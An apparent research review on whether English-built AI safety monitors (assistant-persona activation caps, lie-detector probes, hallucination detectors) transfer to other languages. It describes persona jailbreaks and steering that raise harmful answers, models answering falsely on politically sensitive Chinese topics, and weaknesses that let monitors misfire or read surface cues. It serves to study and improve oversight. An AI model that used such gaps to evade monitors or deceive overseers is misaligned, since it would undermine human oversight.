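A monitor has to work unattended, whereas an auditor can check a feature label before relying on it. The monitor calculates a number while the model talks to a user, and triggers an alarm or a correction when the number crosses a threshold. Researchers have built most such monitors from English conversations. Two kinds have had at least a first test in other languages: monitors that check whether a model is still in its assistant role, and lie detectors.

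### A floor under the assistant persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, told three open models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. They also asked the questions without a role. A language model judged which answers were fully in character. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and subtracted:

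assistant direction = mean default activation − mean role-playing activation.

A high projection onto this direction means the model is behaving like its usual self. The projection stayed high in conversations about coding but drifted down when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. A lower projection in one turn correlated with more harmful answers in the next (r = 0.39 to 0.52).

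To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues "cap" the activations:

new activation = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 10. An activation with a projection of 6 gets 4 units of v added and ends up at 10, while one with a projection of 13 stays as it is. Despite its name, the cap is a floor. In Qwen3-32B, they applied it at layers 46 to 53 of 64. Harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability.

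### The same direction in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues extracted the assistant direction from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts, and nobody checked the translations. The smaller sample made little difference in English, where the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one.

The cosine with the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. It averaged 0.846 in high-resource languages, 0.777 in medium-resource ones and 0.577 in low-resource ones. Noise explains little of the Swahili result. The standard correction, based on how closely repeated runs in each language agreed, raises the cosine only slightly:

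0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41.

A more serious concern is that the model fully took on the role in 82% of its answers in high-resource languages but only 38% in low-resource ones. Filtering out the other answers leaves fewer from which to compute the low-resource directions. Yoo and colleagues repeated the analysis with every answer included and got the same correlation between cosine and web share (0.774). That version has its own weakness, because it includes answers in which the model never left its assistant role. But the pattern appears with and without the filter, so the filter is unlikely to be the cause.

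The size of the difference depends on the method. Anthropic's *persona vectors* pipeline starts from the name and description of a trait, such as "evil", and finds the activation pattern that controls it. When Yoo and colleagues used this kind of method for the assistant character, the average cosines with English rose to 0.918, 0.860 and 0.713 for the three resource levels. The order is the same, but the low-resource languages look much closer to English. The 0.378 for Swahili therefore does not measure how much of the persona it shares with English.

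Yoo and colleagues also tested two models with less multilingual training. The table shows how three properties correlate with a language's share of web pages. The length of the direction is the distance between the default and role-playing averages.

| Property | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the English direction | 0.774 | 0.834 | 0.482 |
| Length of the direction | 0.904 | 0.835 | 0.529 |
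| Default state's projection onto the English direction | 0.831 | 0.862 | 0.657 |

All the correlations are positive, but those for Llama are clearly weaker. Most of the other results come from Qwen alone.

### Ordinary answers below the English threshold

The English threshold fails in all 30 other languages because their average default states in Qwen lie below it. Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections in their data, which they say is about where the model's ordinary answers lie. Even a small downward shift would put a language below it, so the failure in all 30 languages doesn't show that the shifts are large. The trend across languages is more informative. The projection falls steadily as a language's web share falls, so the cap would move the lowest-resource languages furthest.

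Part of this shift may come from differences in activation length between languages rather than from the persona. At layer 32, the typical length ranges from 123 in Greek to 184 in Chinese. If two activations point the same way and one is 20% shorter, its projection is also 20% smaller. Yoo and colleagues corrected for this when they compared the lengths of the directions, which lowered the correlation with web share from 0.904 to 0.820, but they did not correct the threshold comparison.

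They suggest that the model needs a smaller push to leave its assistant role in low-resource languages because it starts out closer to role-playing. As evidence, they report that harmful answers to a persona jailbreak lay 5.7% of the typical activation length from the default state in low-resource languages and 8.0% in high-resource ones. But they measured these distances along the English direction. The cosine between the Swahili and English directions is 0.378, so a move of 10 units along the Swahili direction counts as only 3.8 units along the English one. The measured distances therefore shrink most in the languages whose directions differ most from English.

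An alarm with the English threshold would go off during ordinary Swahili conversations. A cap would keep pushing ordinary answers toward the assistant end, which might make the model safer or make its answers worse. Yoo and colleagues did not run the capped model in other languages, so we don't know which.

### Does steering need the local direction?

They did test steering, using MultiJail requests in nine languages combined with a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. Without steering, Qwen gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the harmful requests. Steering toward the assistant end lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%.

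Steering away from the assistant persona with a language's own direction produced a harmful-answer rate 2.1 percentage points higher than steering with the English direction. That difference is small, but steering away raised the rate by only 6.6 points at most. Steering toward the persona matters more for defense. At low strength, the own-language direction reduced harmful answers by 1.8 points more than the English one, and at high strength the difference was not significant. The English direction therefore still works as a safety intervention across these languages on average, although the average could hide a larger difference in Swahili.

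Cosine similarity predicts such effects poorly in other settings too. *PRISM* (2026) steered three tool-calling models using directions from five languages. Qwen kept the full effect when the direction came from another language, while Llama kept about half of it when steering to induce the behavior. Ministral had the most similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.90, but the smallest effects.

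There is less evidence on other character traits. Yoo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and Kang, which found that vectors for an "evil" persona transfer better from high-resource to low-resource languages than the reverse. This fits the results for refusal, where the English direction worked in Bashkir but the Bashkir direction did not work in English. *Personality Vector* (2025) changes a model's weights instead of its activations. Its vectors trained on English dialogue shifted the personality of Korean and Chinese models as intended.

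### The Chinese exception

Chinese has one of the largest shares of web pages in the sample, but its assistant direction has a cosine of only 0.621 with the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language. It is also less similar to the other 29 non-English directions than they are to each other (average cosine 0.509, compared with 0.785). Yet the Chinese direction is the longest of all (28.3, compared with 23.2 for English), and the Chinese default state is closer to the English assistant end than that of any other non-English language.

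Qwen was probably trained on more Chinese text than the language's share of the web suggests, which could explain the length of the direction but not why it points a different way. Yoo and colleagues propose that the Chinese persona has an extra component. Qwen3 models refuse or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese even when they have learned the answer, and training them to do so may have made rule-following a larger part of the Chinese persona.

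There is little direct evidence for this. Yoo and colleagues used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a direction makes the model more likely to produce. In most languages, the assistant end of the direction was associated with words like "recommendations" and "assistance". In Chinese, "adherence" was near the top of the list, which they take as a sign of rule-following, but the two words listed before it mean "erotic" and "having sex". Extracting the Chinese direction from models made outside China would be a better test of the explanation.

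The exception shows that an unusual direction does not necessarily mean weak safety, since Qwen without steering gave no clearly harmful answers to the jailbreak prompts in Chinese.

### Web share, token counts and vocabulary

Yoo and colleagues entered web share and fertility, measured in tokens per character, into the same regression to separate their effects. The coefficients appear to be standardized, so each is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation.

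| Predicted property | Web share | Fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the English direction | 0.485 (p = 0.002) | −0.429 (p = 0.005) |
| Length of the direction | 0.758 (p < 0.001) | not significant (p = 0.544) |

Web share remains a predictor of both properties, but fertility matters almost as much for the cosine, and on its own correlates with it more strongly (−0.875) than web share does (0.774). Yoo and colleagues correctly conclude that fertility doesn't fully explain the link with web share, but their results also leave a substantial role for tokenization.

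It is unclear how tokenization would have this effect. Yoo and colleagues suggest that averaging over many word fragments, each with little meaning, could dilute the signal. But dilution should make the direction shorter, and fertility does not predict the direction's length once web share is included.

The choice of unit could inflate the result for the cosine. A single Chinese character is often a whole token, so Chinese counts as having very high fertility even when the tokenizer isn't breaking up words. Chinese also has an unusually low cosine, so it alone could create part of the association between fertility and the cosine. In the 26 languages that put spaces between words, the coefficient of web share for the cosine is higher, at 0.649.

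Answer length is a related concern. Yoo and colleagues cut every answer to 96 tokens and found almost the same correlations for the default state, although 96 tokens hold less content in a language that needs more tokens per word.

Vocabulary distance, which was no longer significant once web share was included (p = 0.176), is the number of sounds that must change to turn a basic word in one language into its counterpart in another. It does not measure typological distance, which could still matter, as it seems to for grammatical agreement. Swahili is at the bottom of the ranking but has Latin letters and the same basic word order as English, so neither script nor word order can explain its position. Its agglutinative verbs might contribute, but so might its small share of web text.

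### A perfect lie detector on an easy test

The strongest transfer result comes from lie detection. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) had Qwen2.5 1.5B answer questions about capital cities, either honestly or falsely as part of a role-play. A probe took as input the cosine similarities between a prompt's activations and those from each of 48 neutral English prompts. Trained only on English examples, the probe had an AUC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

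The lie prompts contained role-play instructions and averaged 72.9 tokens, compared with 42.8 for the honest ones, so a probe could have separated them by length alone. Nyoma added neutral filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched, and the AUC stayed at 1.000 in all four languages.

This rules out length, but a bigger problem remains. The lie prompts still set up a fiction game, while the honest ones ask a plain question after some filler. Nyoma acknowledges that in a similar English test across subjects, the probe may have learned to recognize this template. Translation doesn't remove the problem, because a model can recognize a fiction game in German as easily as in English. In the English test, the AUC was at least 0.965 at every layer, even the first. A probe could read a surface cue that early, but a judgment about truth would probably take several layers.

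Some of what the probe learns carries over between kinds of lie. When Nyoma trained it on role-play lies and tested it on a bluffing game, or the reverse, the AUC averaged 0.873 within the same model family. Changing the type of lie and the language together would be a much more informative test of whether the probe detects deception across languages, but Nyoma did not do this.

The test also used easy languages and facts. All four languages are high-resource, and the names of major capitals appear many times even in a small model's training data. A model can lie knowingly in Tamil only if it can recall the truth when asked in Tamil, so the test avoids the cases where a detector is most likely to fail.

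English-only studies give a more realistic idea of how well lie detectors work. *Did you lie?* (2026) asks a model whether it has just lied and applies a probe to the activations at its yes-or-no answer. On a varied set of deceptive answers, the median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing personas with false beliefs, and documents failures caused by role-play and by spurious correlations in the training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) studies different types of deception only in English, and its authors call other languages an open question.

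A wording-only baseline would make scores like Nyoma's easier to interpret. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains classifiers on text instead of model activations to see how much of a probe's score the wording could explain. On most of the true/false datasets it examined, these classifiers did little better than chance, so probes that scored well there must have detected something besides wording. In Nyoma's experiment, a classifier that only distinguished fiction games from plain questions would probably also have an AUC near 1.

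Nyoma's direction also failed as an intervention. Adding it to honest runs produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from deceptive runs never made the model answer truthfully. The evidence that English lie detection transfers is therefore purely correlational.

### False premises in Khmer

Probes for truth and knowledge have had harder tests. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, trained probes to recognize questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" The questions were in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the translations. At the best layer of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained on English questions classified 89% of English questions and 79% of Khmer questions correctly.

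Probes from every other language also transferred worst to Khmer. Khmer and Vietnamese belong to the same language family, and both have almost no inflection and use SVO order. The transfer problem in Khmer is therefore more likely to come from scarce training text, its script or its tokenization than from its grammar.

Khmer probes, by contrast, lost little accuracy in other languages. This seems to contradict Kim and Kang's finding that persona vectors transfer better from high-resource languages. Both findings can be right, because a probe's accuracy also depends on how clearly the activations separate in the language being tested, and English activations separate more clearly than the Khmer ones the probe was trained on. Steering depends more on the quality of the direction, which is likely to be better when it comes from a language the model knows well.

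### When the truth is encoded along a different direction

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, asked eight models to judge 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUC of 0.857 in English but 0.523 in Arabic, barely above guessing. A linear probe on the model's Arabic activations reached 0.871. In every language, including agglutinative Turkish, the probe's AUC was within 0.06 of its English AUC.

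Their example shows how a model can encode the truth and still fail to use it. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the model judges a claim by the first. In English, true claims lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the model is always right. In Arabic, true claims lie at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The second number separates them perfectly, but the first is 4 or 6 for both true and false claims, so moving the threshold can't help. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), and rotating clockwise by 90 degrees fixes the problem. For example, it takes (4, 7) to (−1, 2) and then to (2, 1).

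Ahmad and colleagues fitted a shift and a rotation of this kind for each language, using translated claims without truth labels. They applied it at up to three layers, which they chose using labeled claims. On average this closed 75% of the gap with English, and it raised the Arabic score of the small Llama model from 0.523 to 0.841. The rotation alone achieved 74% of the full gain and the shift alone 43%. Xiao and colleagues had similar success aligning activations for their probes. An English-built monitor may therefore need more than a new threshold in each language, although neither study tested this on the assistant direction or on lies.

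### Detecting hallucinations in Arabic and Amharic

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trained detectors to recognize when a model's answer is factually wrong. The detectors' inputs were mostly measures of how activations and attention change from layer to layer. The table shows AUCs on Arabic answers for detectors trained in each language.

| Model | Trained on Arabic | Trained on English |
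|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 0.647 | 0.507 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.789 | 0.433 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.794 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.706 | 0.667 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.760 | 0.734 |

Phi-4-mini lost nothing in this direction, although Alansari and colleagues say that transfer always lowers performance. The two worst results come from ALLaM, an Arabic–English model, and SILMA, which its developers optimized for Arabic. More Arabic training therefore doesn't guarantee that an English detector will work. Transfer seems to depend on whether a model processes the two languages similarly. The scores may also be inflated, because Alansari and colleagues rescaled the inputs separately for each language, which a monitor built only from English data could not do.

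*MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports a steadier decline. With Mistral 7B, its detector's AUC was 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bengali and 0.785 in Amharic. The order follows resource level, but Bengali and Amharic also differ more from English in grammar and script than French does. The paper presents this as transfer between languages but doesn't make clear whether the detector was trained only on English. If it was also trained on Amharic, the drop would point to a weaker signal in Amharic rather than a failure of English training to transfer.

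None of these studies tests an English-trained truth probe in a language that is both agglutinative and low-resource. Basque would be a good candidate. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had professionals translate TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. Models did worst in Basque, but by less than the researchers had expected, so the models probably know enough of the answers in Basque for a lie-detection test to be meaningful.
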